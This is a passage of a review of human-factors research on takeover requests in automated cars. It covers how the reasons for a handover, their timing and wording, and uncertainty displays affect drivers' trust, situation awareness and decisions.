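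Ebinger and colleagues explain the pattern with mental models, meaning a person's understanding of what a system consists of, how it works and why it works that way. A swerve contradicts the driver's model, so trust drops at once. Trust returns more slowly because the driver first has to revise the model to account for the failure. The researchers had also predicted that a late failure would reduce trust less, because drivers would know the car better by then. But more than 20 kilometres of smooth driving did not lessen the drop, perhaps because drivers learned nothing from it about why the car might swerve.

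If a car explains a failure and trust is back to normal two minutes later, the explanation may have contributed nothing, because trust can recover without one. A convincing test needs a group that receives no reason and a trust rating soon after the event, before trust has recovered on its own. Körber, Prasch and Bengler included both in their study.

### Explaining the limits before the drive

A driver can also learn the reason for a failure before it happens. Kraus and colleagues (2019) tested this in the second of two simulator studies in *The More You Know*. The first study measured how trust changed without such preparation, when 31 people played Tetris in an automated car and had to take over. The table shows average trust on a seven-point scale, with the two groups of the first study combined.

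| Event | Before | Just after | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| First takeover request (31 people) | 5.52 | 5.28 | 5.52 |
| Malfunction, little information beforehand (11 people) | 5.60 | 5.13 | 5.55 |
| Malfunction, explained beforehand (12 people) | 5.75 | 5.67 | 5.83 |

The first takeover request lowered trust slightly and briefly. A second request later in the drive lowered it again. Trust had not recovered by the final rating, but that was the only rating left after the drop. Körber, Prasch and Bengler saw no dip in their group without explanations. The two results are compatible, because a change of a quarter of a point could easily go undetected in a group of 20.

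In the second study, some of the 47 drivers experienced a malfunction in which the car signalled a problem, slowed down and stopped at the side of the road. There were no takeover requests after the automation had started. Beforehand, half of the groups learned that large white surfaces, such as the side of a lorry, could confuse the sensors with reflections and glare. They also received a detailed description of the emergency stop and went through one during practice. The others knew only that the car had a safe mode for malfunctions.

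Trust dropped by 0.47 points among the drivers with little information and by 0.08 among those who had heard the explanation. Only the drop and recovery in the group with little information were statistically significant. Kraus and colleagues conclude that information beforehand can prevent the loss of trust, but they analysed the groups separately and did not test whether one drop was larger than the other. With groups of 11 and 12 people, the difference could be partly due to chance. Drivers may also have stayed calm because they had already sat through a practice stop unharmed, regardless of what they remembered about white lorries.

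Learning about the weakness did not significantly lower people's initial trust. Before the main drive, trust averaged 5.19 in the groups with the explanation and 5.33 in the others. This is encouraging for manufacturers who worry that honesty will put customers off. It is less clear that the explanation helped people calibrate their trust. The car was equally capable in both cases, and although the explanation seems to have softened the shock of the malfunction, both groups that experienced it ended the drive with nearly the same trust, 5.90 and 5.96.

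Either group's trust might have been appropriate. An experimenter could test this by asking drivers to rate their trust on an empty road and again as the car draws level with a large white lorry. If drivers had understood the explanation, their trust should fall beside the lorry even when nothing goes wrong.

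## When the reason should be given

A car can give the reason for a takeover request before it issues the request, at the same moment, after the driver has taken over, or only when the driver asks. The timing matters because a spoken reason can last several seconds, and a driver who has just looked up from a film may have only seven seconds to take over. Giving the reason early avoids this rush, but it also alerts the driver earlier, so researchers can easily mistake a benefit of the extra time for a benefit of the reason.

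### Early notice, with and without a reason

The driver study by Wiehr and colleagues, which included the message about the erratic red car, makes it possible to separate the two. Twenty-three people aged 21 to 29 played a number puzzle on a tablet while a simulated car drove them through a city towards a construction zone. Fifteen seconds before the zone, a beep signalled them to take over, and they then had to deal with a hazard such as a weaving car or a lorry with an unsecured load. Each person went through four versions that differed in what the car said and when.

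| Version | 30 seconds before the zone | 15 seconds before the zone | Mean rank (1 = best) | Time pressure (20-point scale) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beep only | Nothing | Beep | 3.61 | 6.57 |
| Late reason | Nothing | Beep, then the reason | 2.83 | 5.53 |
| Early notice | "In 15 seconds, you will get a handover request" | Beep | 1.87 | 2.48 |
| Early notice with reason | The reason | Beep | 1.70 | 5.35 |

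Thirteen people ranked early notice with a reason first, and eight ranked early notice without one first. Nobody ranked the beep alone first, and 16 ranked it last. The mean ranks suggest that drivers mostly want time. Early notice improved the mean rank by 1.74 places when the car gave no reason and by 1.13 when it did. Adding a reason improved it by 0.78 places without early notice and by only 0.17 with it. Only the gains from early notice were statistically significant, and they averaged about three times the gains from adding a reason.

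Wiehr and colleagues conclude that drivers felt most rushed with the beep alone, but the larger difference is between early notice without a reason, which drivers rated 2.48 for time pressure, and the other three versions, which they rated between 5.35 and 6.57. Drivers who heard the reason early had as much warning as those who heard the plain notice, yet they felt almost as rushed as drivers who had no warning before the beep.

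This result needs to be replicated, because a combined test of all the questionnaire scales found no significant difference between the versions. Trust did not differ either, but the study could have missed a moderate effect on it, because the pandemic closed the university before the team reached its planned 48 participants and each person tried each version only once. The study also reports people's opinions of the handovers, not how well they drove.

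### How long a message the time budget allows

Giving the reason early did little to relieve the time pressure, probably because the message was long. The warning about the red car is 35 words in English, which would take 14 seconds to say at 150 words a minute. The drivers heard it in German, so the actual duration may have differed.

When the car gave this reason early, it would have finished speaking about a second before the beep, so drivers spent nearly all of their extra 15 seconds listening. The plain notice has 15 words and takes 6 seconds, which left 9 quiet seconds to put down the tablet and look at the road. Eight people complained that the early reason took too long or contained too much information. One preferred the plain notice because it let them form their own idea of the situation.

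When the reason followed the beep, it took up nearly all of the 15 seconds drivers had to take over. The words "take over" came about 12 seconds in, and "construction zone" came at the end. Someone who reacted after 2.72 seconds, the overall average in the 2019 meta-analysis, would have heard only "Be alert to the erratic red car". One driver understood the beep but forgot to take over because the explanation was distracting. Four felt pressured or unsure, although two said the late reason helped them focus.

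The same arithmetic shows which messages fit into a shorter time budget.

| Spoken message | Words | Speaking time | Left of 7 seconds | Left of 15 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Roadworks" | 1 | 0.4 s | 6.6 s | 14.6 s |
| "Broken-down car in your lane" | 5 | 2.0 s | 5.0 s | 13.0 s |
| The plain early notice | 15 | 6.0 s | 1.0 s | 9.0 s |
| The warning about the red car | 35 | 14.0 s | None | 1.0 s |

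Drivers don't lose all the time a message takes to speak, because they can look up and reach for the wheel while they listen. Word order therefore matters. "Roadworks, take over" gives the cause and the request in just over a second, and any detail that the driver can safely miss can follow. Written text has no fixed duration, but drivers can't watch the road while they read it.

### What extra time does without a reason

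If time accounts for most of the benefit, an early warning should help even when it gives no reason. *Priming Drivers before Handover in Semi-Autonomous Cars* (van der Heiden, Iqbal and Janssen, 2017) tested such a warning with 24 people in a simulator. The car handed back control because of fog, roadworks, a parked car or a dog in the road. On some drives, beeps began about 20 seconds before the handover, either in three separate bursts or in a continuous series that sped up.

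Without beeps, people who were busy with a phone looked at the road for 23% of those 20 seconds. This rose to 49% with the bursts and 54% with the quickening beeps. Drivers also put the phone down sooner and slowed down earlier after taking over. Slow reactions also seemed to become rarer. Drivers took more than 0.6 seconds to respond in 9 of 48 handovers without beeps, 5 with the bursts and 2 with the quickening beeps.

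The paper's conclusion that the handovers became safer is less certain. Drivers did something unsafe, such as leaving the road, in 13 of 96 handovers without beeps, 13 with the bursts and 8 with the quickening beeps. The lower figure could easily be due to chance. Early warnings also had a drawback. Before the beeps were due, drivers who could count on them looked at the road only 4 to 5% of the time, compared with 9% for drivers who knew that none would come.

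Drivers given a longer time budget use only part of it before they respond, as in the experiment by Wu and colleagues. *Enjoy the Ride Consciously with CAWA* (Pakdamanian, Kraus and colleagues, 2022) cites studies in which each additional second of time budget lengthened reaction time by 0.27 seconds on average.

### A reason just before the request

In *Autonomous Driving*, Walch, Lange and colleagues (2015) found that drivers took longer to put their hands on the wheel when the car gave a reason. At least part of the delay comes from how the researchers measured it.

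Thirty people watched videos while a simulated car drove at 80 km/h towards a bank of fog. In two versions, the car told them to take over without giving a reason, either four or six seconds before the fog. In the third, it displayed and spoke "caution fog", then asked them to take over two seconds later. Touching the wheel gave the driver full control at once. Drivers put their hands on the wheel significantly later in the version with the reason than in either of the others.

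But Walch and colleagues started timing at the first warning. In the version with the reason, this was the fog message, which came two seconds before the request to take over. The average time across all three versions was 1.75 seconds. If the two plain requests averaged 1.5 seconds, the version with the reason averaged about 2.24, or a quarter of a second after the request. Many drivers would then have been reaching for the wheel before the request came.

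The experiment still points to drawbacks in giving the reason first. A car that uses the first two seconds of a short time budget to explain issues the request two seconds later than it could have. The messages also covered part of the driver's view for four seconds instead of two, and Walch and colleagues suggest removing them as soon as the driver intervenes. The reason was of little use here because drivers could already see the fog. More than half still preferred to hear it, while a fifth preferred the plain request.

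Only a third of the drivers said they had tried to take in the scene before they intervened, so the faster hand responses to the plain requests don't show that those requests worked better.

*The Design of Informative Take-Over Requests for Semi-Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems* (2024) is mainly about how to word messages for drone operators, but it also reviews earlier research on timing. It concludes that drivers generally benefit from an alert before the request and need time to process an explanation before they take control. Neither Walch and colleagues nor Wiehr and colleagues tested a reason of one or two words spoken with the request, which might take drivers almost no extra time to process.

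### After the takeover

A reason given after the driver has taken control comes too late to help with that takeover, but it doesn't have to fit into the time budget. Its main use is to prepare the driver for the next takeover. Körber, Prasch and Bengler gave drivers reasons afterwards, which made them feel better informed but did not raise their trust.

Du and colleagues, studying a car that never handed over control, found that trust was higher when explanations came seven seconds before a manoeuvre than when they came within a second afterwards or not at all. Averaged over both timings, explanations made no significant difference to trust.

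This is weaker support for explaining early than it looks, because the events differed as well as the timing. The early explanations covered an oversized vehicle, heavy traffic and an approaching police car. The late ones covered a police car on the hard shoulder, a road obstruction and a lorry that had stopped abruptly. Swerving around a lorry may reduce people's trust more than slowing down for a wide load, whenever the explanation comes. The early messages also announced the manoeuvre, for example with "Slowing down", so they gave people time to prepare as well as a reason.

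A car that explains a handover afterwards should wait until the driver has regained stable control. Wiehr and colleagues cite a 2014 study by Merat and colleagues in which this took drivers around 40 seconds, so an explanation after 10 seconds could still distract from driving. Waiting a minute would avoid this, but the car should immediately give any reason that affects how the driver should drive, such as a failing tyre.

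### Only when the driver asks

The car can also let the driver choose whether to hear the reason. Taylor, Wang and Jeon (2023), in *Reliable and transparent in-vehicle agents lead to higher behavioral trust*, tested this with 30 people and two small humanoid robots that spoke for the car. On the first drive, the robot said what was happening or what to do and immediately explained why. On the second, it gave only the first part, and drivers could ask for more by saying "more information" up to twice per event. Everything the robot said was true for half of the people, while one in three pieces of information was false for the rest.

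Few drivers asked for the reason often. Nine of the 30 never asked, and only three asked about more than four events. Eighteen preferred to hear everything at once, and some of them said that having to ask could be dangerous when time was short. Drivers also reported more effort with the robot that waited to be asked. The 12 who preferred that robot found it concise and less distracting, and liked deciding how much they heard.

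Drivers took over equally quickly whether the robot explained everything or waited, but they were slower when some of its information was false (2.45 seconds) than when all of it was true (1.54 seconds). Taylor and colleagues suggest that people who heard something false had to check it against the road before acting. Timing started only after the robot had said "please take over", so the figures exclude any time spent listening before that.

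With the robot that waited, drivers who received false information also obeyed fewer takeover requests than those who received only true information, but the two groups obeyed about equally often with the robot that explained everything. Taylor and colleagues conclude that full explanations led people to trust an unreliable robot too much.

This conclusion is shaky because drivers ignored only 9 of the 240 requests in the whole experiment, so the difference depends on a few decisions. The robot that waited was also always tested second. By then, drivers in the unreliable group had completed a whole drive with false information, which could have made them more sceptical of any robot. Ignoring a request also carried little risk, because the simulated car avoided the obstacle by itself.

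Asking for the reason makes most sense when nothing is urgent. A driver who has 10 minutes before a motorway exit can ask why the automation will stop there. With 7 seconds left, asking and waiting for an answer would take time the driver needs to look at the road.

### Which causes allow early notice

How early a car can tell the driver why it is handing back control depends on when the car gets the information. The United Nations text of Regulation 157 classes roadworks as an unplanned event, but a car with good traffic data could know about many of them well ahead.

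| Cause | When the car could know | Suitable time for the reason |
|---|---|---|
| End of the mapped road or a planned exit | At the start of the journey | Well before the request |
| Roadworks listed in traffic data | Minutes ahead | Well before the request |
| Fog | Minutes ahead with weather reports, otherwise as the sensors' range falls | Early if possible, otherwise a word with the request |
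| Broken-down car | Seconds ahead with its own sensors, longer if another car reports it | Early if possible, otherwise a word with the request |
| Load falling from a lorry | As it happens | After the takeover |
| Sudden loss of a sensor | As it happens | After the takeover, unless the car can keep driving for a while |

For planned takeovers, a silent display may replace a spoken warning. Holländer and Pfleging, in *Preparing Drivers for Planned Control Transitions in Automated Cars* (2018), gave 24 people either a countdown in seconds or a shrinking bar beside the video, email or chat they were busy with. Three-quarters preferred the bar, which they could follow in their peripheral vision. Both displays showed when the takeover would come but gave no reason for it. Drivers would have ample time to read one, such as "motorway exit".

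*When there is no rush to take over* (2026) reports an experiment with 32 people on takeovers at motorway exits. A three-stage request, which moved from information to a warning and then a command, led drivers to look at the road and take over faster than a single request did. It also raised their trust and reduced their mental workload. The stages added both information and warning, so the experiment doesn't show how much the information contributed.

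Roadside equipment could give automated cars early notice of places where many of them have trouble. *Prototyping and Evaluation of Infrastructure-Assisted Transition of Control for Cooperative Automated Vehicles* (2021) describes areas, such as roadworks, where several cars may hand control back to their drivers at the same time. Drivers who have just taken over can drive erratically for a while, so several of them close together could endanger one another. With enough notice, the cars could spread out their takeover requests as well as give drivers the reason for them.

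When the cause is still unknown, the car can at most give an early warning without a reason. Pakdamanian and colleagues tested messages such as "Please pay attention" about 40 seconds before the takeover request, partly because sensors usually limit the time budget to 5–7 seconds. Their simulator software had the hazard's timing in advance. A real car would need to detect some sign of trouble that far ahead, and drivers would learn to ignore the warnings if false alarms were frequent.

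No car can predict the sudden loss of a sensor, but one with enough backup sensors can sometimes postpone the takeover. Under Regulation 157, the failure of a single sensor counts as severe only if something else also affects safe operation. If the remaining sensors can keep the car safe for another 30 seconds, the car has time to tell the driver "front camera failed" before asking them to take over.

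## Whether a reason helps the driver choose what to do

A driver who hears "front camera failed" 30 seconds before a takeover has plenty of time to understand the message but may not drive any differently because of it. The case for reasons as an aid to decisions depends on three premises:

- The driver cannot already see the cause.
- Different causes call for different actions.
- The driver has time to take the message in.

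If all three hold, a driver who hears only an alarm has to guess what to do, while a driver who is also told the reason can make an informed choice. If any one fails, the driver may still like having the reason, but it is unlikely to change which manoeuvre they choose.

| Cause | Hidden from the driver? | Calls for a different action? | Time for the message? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of a sensor | Yes | Rarely | Only if the car can keep driving for a while |
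| Roadworks | Only from a distance | Yes | Yes, if they are in the traffic data |
| End of the mapped road | Yes | No, but the driver may not know that | Yes |

Telling drivers which sensor has failed usually does not help them choose what to do. People steer by eye, so for the next few seconds they would drive the same way whether the camera or the radar had stopped working. An exception would be a camera that the automatic emergency braking also uses, because the driver should then leave a larger gap to the vehicle ahead.

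All three premises hold for roadworks only when the takeover request comes early. Even then, the message "roadworks ahead" gives the driver a reason to slow down but doesn't specify which lane is closed.

A reason is useful if the driver would have done something worse without it, even when the right action is just to drive normally. For example, when automation hands back control because the mapped road is ending, the driver only needs to keep driving as usual, but a driver who doesn't know the reason may brake needlessly.

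A reason can improve the driver's choice only when the driver would otherwise choose wrongly. Suppose that seven in ten takeover requests come from an obstacle ahead and three from a map limit or a sensor fault, and that a driver who hears only an alarm always brakes. Braking is right for the seven obstacles, so reasons can improve at most three takeovers in ten. If the driver can see that the road is clear in two of those three, a reason can help in only one. An experiment that averages over all ten would find a small benefit, although the reason might matter a great deal in that one takeover.

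When the driver can't see why the car is handing back control, there is often time to explain, because the car usually learns early about things that are still out of sight, such as distant roadworks. Visible causes often leave no time for a message, as when a load falls from a lorry. A sudden loss of tyre pressure is an important exception because the driver can't see it but has little time to respond, so the message has to be very short.

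### When the obvious move is the wrong one

Drones are a good test because an operator can easily misread the situation from the camera picture. In *The Design of Informative Take-Over Requests for Semi-Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems*, Gundappa and colleagues describe a drone that becomes unstable in strong wind at high altitude while its camera shows a mountain ahead. An operator who relies on the picture might climb to clear the mountain and meet even stronger wind, while one who knows about the wind would descend.

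The online experiment had 400 participants, who did not need experience with drones. Each watched ten videos in which a drone flew by itself for 20 to 30 seconds and then got into difficulty. A 10-second takeover request followed. Participants then had up to 7 seconds to choose one of six options: up, down, left, right or two ways to land. The instructions had explained that wind is stronger higher up, that fog is thicker near the ground and that rain and snow would damage the drone.

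Ten icons around the picture showed readings such as wind speed, altitude and battery level. All three groups could see the icons, so they had the same facts available. The first group heard only beeps and had to find the important facts themselves. For the second group, the icons relevant to the problem lit up in yellow. The third group got the yellow icons and also heard the cause in a full sentence.

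The table shows how often people chose a correct solution. The last column follows from the other two, because about the same number of people saw each scenario.

| Takeover request | All 20 scenarios | 13 scenarios kept for the main analysis | 7 scenarios left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beeps only | 48.7% | 48.7% | 49% |
| Beep and highlighted icons | 51.3% | 56.9% | 41% |
| Beep, highlighted icons and spoken cause | 57.3% | 67.6% | 38% |

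The group that heard the cause did significantly better in the 13 scenarios than both other groups. The highlighted icons already marked the same facts, so the speech helped by doing more than pointing them out.

But Gundappa and colleagues chose the 13 scenarios after looking at the results. They left out those in which people noticed the cause and then chose wrongly, because they mainly wanted to know whether the request drew attention to the cause. Those scenarios need to be included to find out whether a reason helps people choose. Across all 20 scenarios, the spoken cause and highlighted icons together raised accuracy by 8.6 percentage points compared with beeps, and the speech accounted for 6.0 of those points. The paper reports no significance test for these smaller gains.

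Five of the omitted scenarios combined a broken propeller or camera with an obstacle in the drone's path, at a place where it could not land. Many people learned of the damage and chose to land immediately. One icon could show that landing was impossible, but it did not light up because it was unrelated to the cause. In the other two scenarios, the landing options were unclear.

The reason may therefore have made some decisions worse. The paper reports the same accuracy for beeps alone in both sets of scenarios, which could be a coincidence or a mistake, so the comparison with beeps in the last column is uncertain. People who heard the cause were right 68% of the time in the scenarios that the researchers kept and 38% of the time in the others, and this difference doesn't depend on the figure for beeps.

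These scenarios show that the person must also know what to do about the cause, a step the three premises leave out. "Broken propeller" suggests landing, just as "tyre losing pressure" might suggest braking hard, and either response can be a mistake. Participants' own ratings fit this account. Those who heard the cause were more confident than the beeps-only group that they had recognised the critical situation, but they did not find the solution significantly more obvious. Some asked for messages hinting at the solution.

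### Shorter messages

Gundappa and colleagues also tested whether fewer words would help. One group heard "The drone is flying in strong wind at a very high altitude", which takes 3.2 seconds, and another heard "Strong wind! High altitude!", which takes 2.1 seconds. The short version made people neither faster nor more accurate. People who heard the full sentences did slightly better, though chance could explain the difference.

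This is weak evidence against short messages in cars, because a shorter message couldn't save time in the experiment. The six options appeared 10 seconds after the request began, however soon the voice finished. For a driver with 7 seconds to take over, saving 1.1 seconds would free about a sixth of that time. The result does suggest that cutting a sentence down to fragments doesn't make it easier to understand.

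Another version lit up each icon only when the voice mentioned it. This did not help either, and it may have delayed information that people could have used sooner.

### When the cause is already in view

The online study by Colley and colleagues is the main evidence against adding information to the request, but its viewers could see the cause for themselves. The car in the video drove towards roadworks and issued its request 11 seconds before the end. Viewers were instructed to follow the whole drive attentively and had no other task, so most could presumably have noticed the roadworks without a message.

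Afterwards, they answered four factual questions: how many people were on the construction site, what the speed limit was, whether their car had overtaken a truck, and what colour the vehicle in front was. The table shows the average number of correct answers. The visual versions also had a warning sound.

| What the car presented | Visual only | With speech |
|---|---|---|
| No request at all | 1.72 | Not tested |
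| Request with a countdown | 1.16 | 1.12 |
| The same with "roadwork ahead" | 1.16 | 1.20 |
| Details such as distance and speed limit | 1.72 | 1.40 |
| The same kind of details, with objects highlighted on the road | 1.72 | 1.84 |

Adding the reason made no difference to the score on the display and almost none with speech. This is unsurprising, because "roadwork ahead" answers none of the four questions. The richer displays showed the speed limit, and 16 of the 25 people who saw the visual version with details gave it correctly, compared with two of the 25 who saw the reason. The score therefore partly measured whether people had read the display. None of the questions asked which lane was open or what the viewer would do next.

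The higher ratings in this study also provide little evidence about the value of reasons. Colley and colleagues compared the eight displays with a car that drove up to the roadworks without requesting anything. On a five-point scale for whether the car asked them to take over in time, viewers gave that car 2.36, the visual request without a reason 4.24, and the visual request with a reason 3.92. The eight displays did not differ significantly from one another in these ratings, so viewers probably valued the warning itself.

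Colley and colleagues conclude that a car only needs to tell the driver that they must take over. Their result supports this for an attentive person approaching visible roadworks, but it can't show what someone absorbed in a film needs.

They also object more generally that a car with all the relevant information about a situation could probably handle it alone, making the takeover unnecessary. This is a good argument against relying on displays that mark every worker and vehicle on the site. It is weaker against giving reasons, because a car can detect that its map ends in 2 kilometres, or that its camera is blocked, and still be unable to continue.

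### When the cause doesn't settle the action

If sensor loss rarely changes what the driver should do, a message about it should not improve performance much. Fu, Zou and Tan (2024), in *Exploring the Impact of Interpretable Information Types on Driver's Situational Awareness*, compared four requests: one without an explanation, one with the reason for the failure, one with its outcome (what the failure leaves the car unable to do) and one with both.

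Twenty people aged 22 to 29 tried all four in a simulator. The car drove through a city at 50 km/h and, 100 to 150 metres before a junction, asked them to take over, which left roughly 7 to 11 seconds. A takeover counted as successful if the driver then went in the direction shown on the navigation display.

| Explanation | Successful takeovers out of 20 |
|---|---|
| None | 4 |
| Reason | 7 |
| Outcome | 14 |
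| Reason and outcome | 18 |

Giving drivers only the reason added three successes, which could easily be chance, while giving them only the outcome added ten. The reason alone still significantly raised drivers' ratings of their own situation awareness. Earlier studies found a similar gap, with trust and satisfaction improving without a matching gain in performance.

Fu, Zou and Tan explain that a message about the outcome spares drivers from working out what the car can no longer do, as they must when told only which part has failed. This is plausible, but success in this experiment is an odd way to measure it. Drivers had to choose the correct direction, which was shown on the navigation display and not in either kind of message. Drivers given no explanation succeeded less often than if they had picked one of the three directions at random, which would work about a third of the time. Perhaps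 many of them did not realise in time that they now had to follow the route themselves, and the message about the outcome made this clear.

Drivers' opinions seem to follow a similar pattern. *Designing Alert Systems in Takeover Transitions* (Du, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) compared messages that explained why something was happening with messages that also said what would happen next. According to a summary in *The Impact of Autonomous Driving Takeover Assistance Information Design* (Xie and Yuan, 2024), drivers found the warning less useful when it explained only why, and most useful when it included both.

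This differs from the braking experiment by Koo and colleagues, in which the combined message annoyed people most. But that message added what the car was doing at that moment, and the student participants did not have to respond to the obstacle. Information about what is coming is more likely to justify a longer message when the driver has to act next.

### Adding advice to the reason

Xie and Yuan tested advice as well as explanations. Their 20 drivers approached roadworks on a simulated motorway, and the car prompted them to take over when the time to collision fell below 6 seconds. The first version of the instrument panel showed basic information about the car, the traffic and the route. The second added an explanation of the car's behaviour and an analysis of the hazard ahead, and the third also recommended an action.

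| Display | Successful takeovers | Drivers who braked | Mean response time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic information | 60% | 30% | 5.0 s |
| With explanation and hazard analysis | 80% | 15% | 4.5 s |
| With recommended action as well | 90% | 5% | 4.2 s |

The explanation and hazard analysis together improved results more than the advice did. This fits the argument for giving reasons better than the sensor experiment does, because roadworks affect what the driver should do, and a driver looking at an instrument panel may not have seen them yet. But the increase from 60% to 80% was only four of the 20 drivers, which would not be statistically significant even if nobody did worse with the explanation. Each driver also used all three displays, so practice could explain part of the improvement if everyone used them in the same order.

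The advice mainly helped the ten drivers with less than five years' experience. For the others, it made no significant difference to success, braking or response time. This is consistent with experienced drivers being able to work out what to do from the cause, which novices often can't. The drone operators who tried to land with a broken propeller were also novices.

Pointing out a hazard without showing a way around it may make drivers' responses worse. Xie and Yuan describe a 2018 experiment by Eriksson and colleagues in which a display marked obstacles with a sphere, free and blocked lanes with coloured carpets, and recommended actions with arrows. The sphere alone did not improve drivers' decisions and led to more unnecessary braking. The sphere showed only where the obstacle was, but a spoken "obstacle ahead" could have the same effect on a driver who doesn't know whether the next lane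 is free.

In Xie and Yuan's experiment, drivers followed 95% of the recommendations they were given. That is good when the recommendation is right, but a driver who follows "steer left" without looking depends entirely on the car having detected everything in the left lane, at a moment when the car has reached the limit of what it can handle. Giving a reason instead avoids this risk because it leaves the choice to the driver, who can check the reason against the road.

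### Speech, text and light

Whether a reason helps also depends on how the car presents it. In *Investigating effects of multimodal explanations using multiple In-vehicle displays for takeover request*, Lee, Hong and colleagues (2023) had 82 people take over a simulated car in several kinds of urgent situation. The researchers varied three displays: the alert sounded with or without speech, the instrument cluster showed either no text or text on a coloured background, and the ambient light either stayed one colour or changed.

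Speech gave the best overall results on takeover time and errors, followed by text in the instrument cluster. The changing light had little or no effect. Explanations on two displays worked better than explanations on one or all three. A second display can reach a driver who misses the first, while the extra processing a third requires may outweigh its benefit, but the overall scores can't confirm this.

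This study measured errors, so it is more relevant to drivers' choices than studies that measured only speed. It also shows that a spoken explanation doesn't have to slow the driver down, although one seemed to in the fog experiment by Walch and colleagues. However, one group heard a voice giving an explanation, while the others heard only an alert. A voice that said "take over now" might have produced some of the same benefit, so the effect of the reason can be isolated only by comparing the explanation with such an instruction.

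A reason can speed up a driver's response without helping the driver choose what to do. In Zhang and colleagues' test of accident messages, drivers took over faster when given a reason, but all four messages pointed to the same action, slowing down, and the simulated road had no other traffic to avoid. The faster takeovers therefore aren't evidence that drivers made better decisions.

### A slower start and a smoother manoeuvre

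A message that takes longer to interpret can still improve what the driver does afterwards. *Multimodal Takeover Requests for Drivers with Hearing Loss* (Chu, Lo and Huang, 2026) compared a plain alert, an instruction and information about the traffic in a simulator experiment with 40 drivers. The signals were given without sound, as an image, vibrations in the seat or both. Half of the drivers wore earplugs and headphones to simulate hearing loss, but the simulated hearing loss had no significant overall effect.

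The car drove at 60 mph in the middle of three lanes until roadworks blocked its lane and the vehicle in front stopped. Drivers had to brake, then steer left or right depending on how close the cars in the neighbouring lanes were. The plain alert was a red circle, and the instruction was a green arrow towards the safer lane. The informative signal showed a red car coming up from behind on the left or right. Each signal had a matching vibration pattern.

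Drivers first touched the brake or moved the wheel after 1.45 seconds with the plain alert, 1.58 with the informative signal and 1.61 with the instruction. At 60 mph, a car travels about 4 metres in the extra time. The type of information had no significant overall effect on when drivers began to steer around the obstacle, so some of the plain alert's early advantage may have disappeared by then.

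When image and vibration were combined, the plain alert also led to the most violent manoeuvres. The table shows the peak acceleration from braking and swerving together, averaged across takeovers.

| Combined image and vibration | Maximum acceleration |
|---|---|
| Plain alert | 9.1 m/s² |
| Instruction | 8.1 m/s² |
| Position of a nearby car | 7.6 m/s² |

Chu and colleagues suggest that drivers who knew about the traffic could plan the manoeuvre before starting it. They recommend a plain alert when time is very short and an informative one when there is more time. But the gain in smoothness depended on the combination. When the seat alone conveyed the other car's position, drivers manoeuvred more abruptly than when they could see the image, possibly because a new vibration pattern is hard to interpret. Drivers responded most slowly to an instruction through the seat alone, taking 2.94 seconds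 to begin steering.

The informative signal helped drivers work out which neighbouring lane was safe, which they didn't already know. It did not give the reason for the takeover request. The reason was roadworks that were the same every time and in plain view, so naming them would have added almost nothing to what drivers knew. On a road where the cause is obvious, a few words about the traffic may therefore be a better use of the time budget than a reason.

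Chu and colleagues measured the speed and smoothness of the takeovers but not how often drivers picked the safer lane, so it is unknown how much the signals improved the choice itself. The experiment also didn't test incorrect signals. If the car overlooked a vehicle in the left lane, a driver who relied on its signal might steer into that vehicle.

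## What automation uncertainty is and where the figure comes from

A car gives the reason for a takeover request once, but an uncertainty display needs a figure throughout the drive, even when nothing has gone wrong.

Automation uncertainty is uncertainty in the system's inputs, its interpretation of the scene or its ability to keep driving. Kunze and colleagues include any uncertainty that arises as the system collects data, transforms them and produces an output. Automation uncertainty is easy to confuse with three related quantities. The figures in the table are invented.

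| Quantity | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | How often does the system succeed over many cases? | It kept its lane on 980 of 1,000 foggy stretches |
| Confidence | How likely is success in this case, by the system's own estimate? | 70% for the foggy stretch ahead |
| Uncertainty | How much doubt is left in this case? | 30%, or a spread of 2 metres in an estimated position |
| Risk | How bad would an error be? | Drifting onto an empty hard shoulder, or into a lorry |

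A car that is 98% reliable in fog can still reach a stretch where it will probably fail, and only a confidence figure for that stretch could warn the driver. High uncertainty doesn't always mean high risk. *Surveying Uncertainty Representation*, a 2025 paper on how engineers model uncertainty, gives the example of a self-driving car with noisy camera images. The noise creates uncertainty, but the paper rates its risk as low because the software that uses the images allows for it. Low uncertainty can also carry high risk, such as 1% uncertainty about whether the lane is clear at 120 km/h.

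### From the sensors to the plan

When a car on a motorway is catching up with a van in the next lane, the car's sensors measure the distance to the van with some error. *Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (2025), a review, attributes such errors to measurement noise, limited range, poor calibration and low resolution. Recognition software then estimates what the object is and where its edges are. The detectors tested in *Query2Uncertainty* (Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues, 2026) give each object a class, such as car or pedestrian, with a confidence score. They also draw a three-dimensional box around the object and estimate the uncertainty in the box's position, size and direction.

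The next step is to predict where the van will go, which becomes much more uncertain with each second further ahead. In *Uncertainty-Aware Optimization for Physics-Aware Highway Trajectory Prediction*, Chugh and Dorn (2026) predicted the paths of vehicles on German motorways from three seconds of earlier movement. Their best version had a typical error of 4 centimetres one second ahead and 1.87 metres five seconds ahead.

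Finally, the car has to choose its own path. *Using Ensemble Diffusion to Estimate Uncertainty for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Wintel, Høeg and colleagues, 2025) describes a planner that produces 128 candidate paths from the same instant of sensor data, each starting from different random noise. If the candidates differ too much in speed, the car brakes. On one simulator benchmark, this rule raised the driving score, which combines progress with penalties for collisions and red lights, by 1.7%. On another, it reduced collisions from 1.10 to 1.02 per kilometre, but the score didn't improve because the car ran out of time more often.

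Such a spread would make a poor trigger for a takeover request. The candidate paths cover only the next 2 seconds, much less than a 7-second time budget. They can also differ for harmless reasons, for instance at a junction where the car could safely go or wait.

Uncertainty from an early stage gets lost if the software passes on only its best guess. *Interpretable Collision Avoidance and Feasibility Guarantees through an Uncertainty Aware Pipeline* (Xu, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes software that avoids this at a simulated junction. The software estimates how likely another vehicle is to go straight, turn left or turn right, and forecasts a path for each option. It then adds the uncertainty about the car's own position and calculates the probability of a collision. In one scene, the other vehicle had a 79% probability of going straight, and the probability of a collision on that path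 was 42%. This exceeded the 1% limit, so the car gave way. None of the simulated trials ended in a collision, compared with 36% for a planner that treated the forecasts as certain.

*The Impact of Class Uncertainty Propagation in Perception-Based Motion Planning* (Shah, Ivanovic and colleagues, 2026) shows the benefit less clearly. It compares a prediction model designed to use uncertainty about each object's type with one that ignores it. When the car planned 8 seconds ahead, its overall driving score was 0.79 with the uncertainty-aware model and 0.55 with the other. But the benchmark supplied no uncertainty about object types, so using that information during the drive can't explain the higher score.

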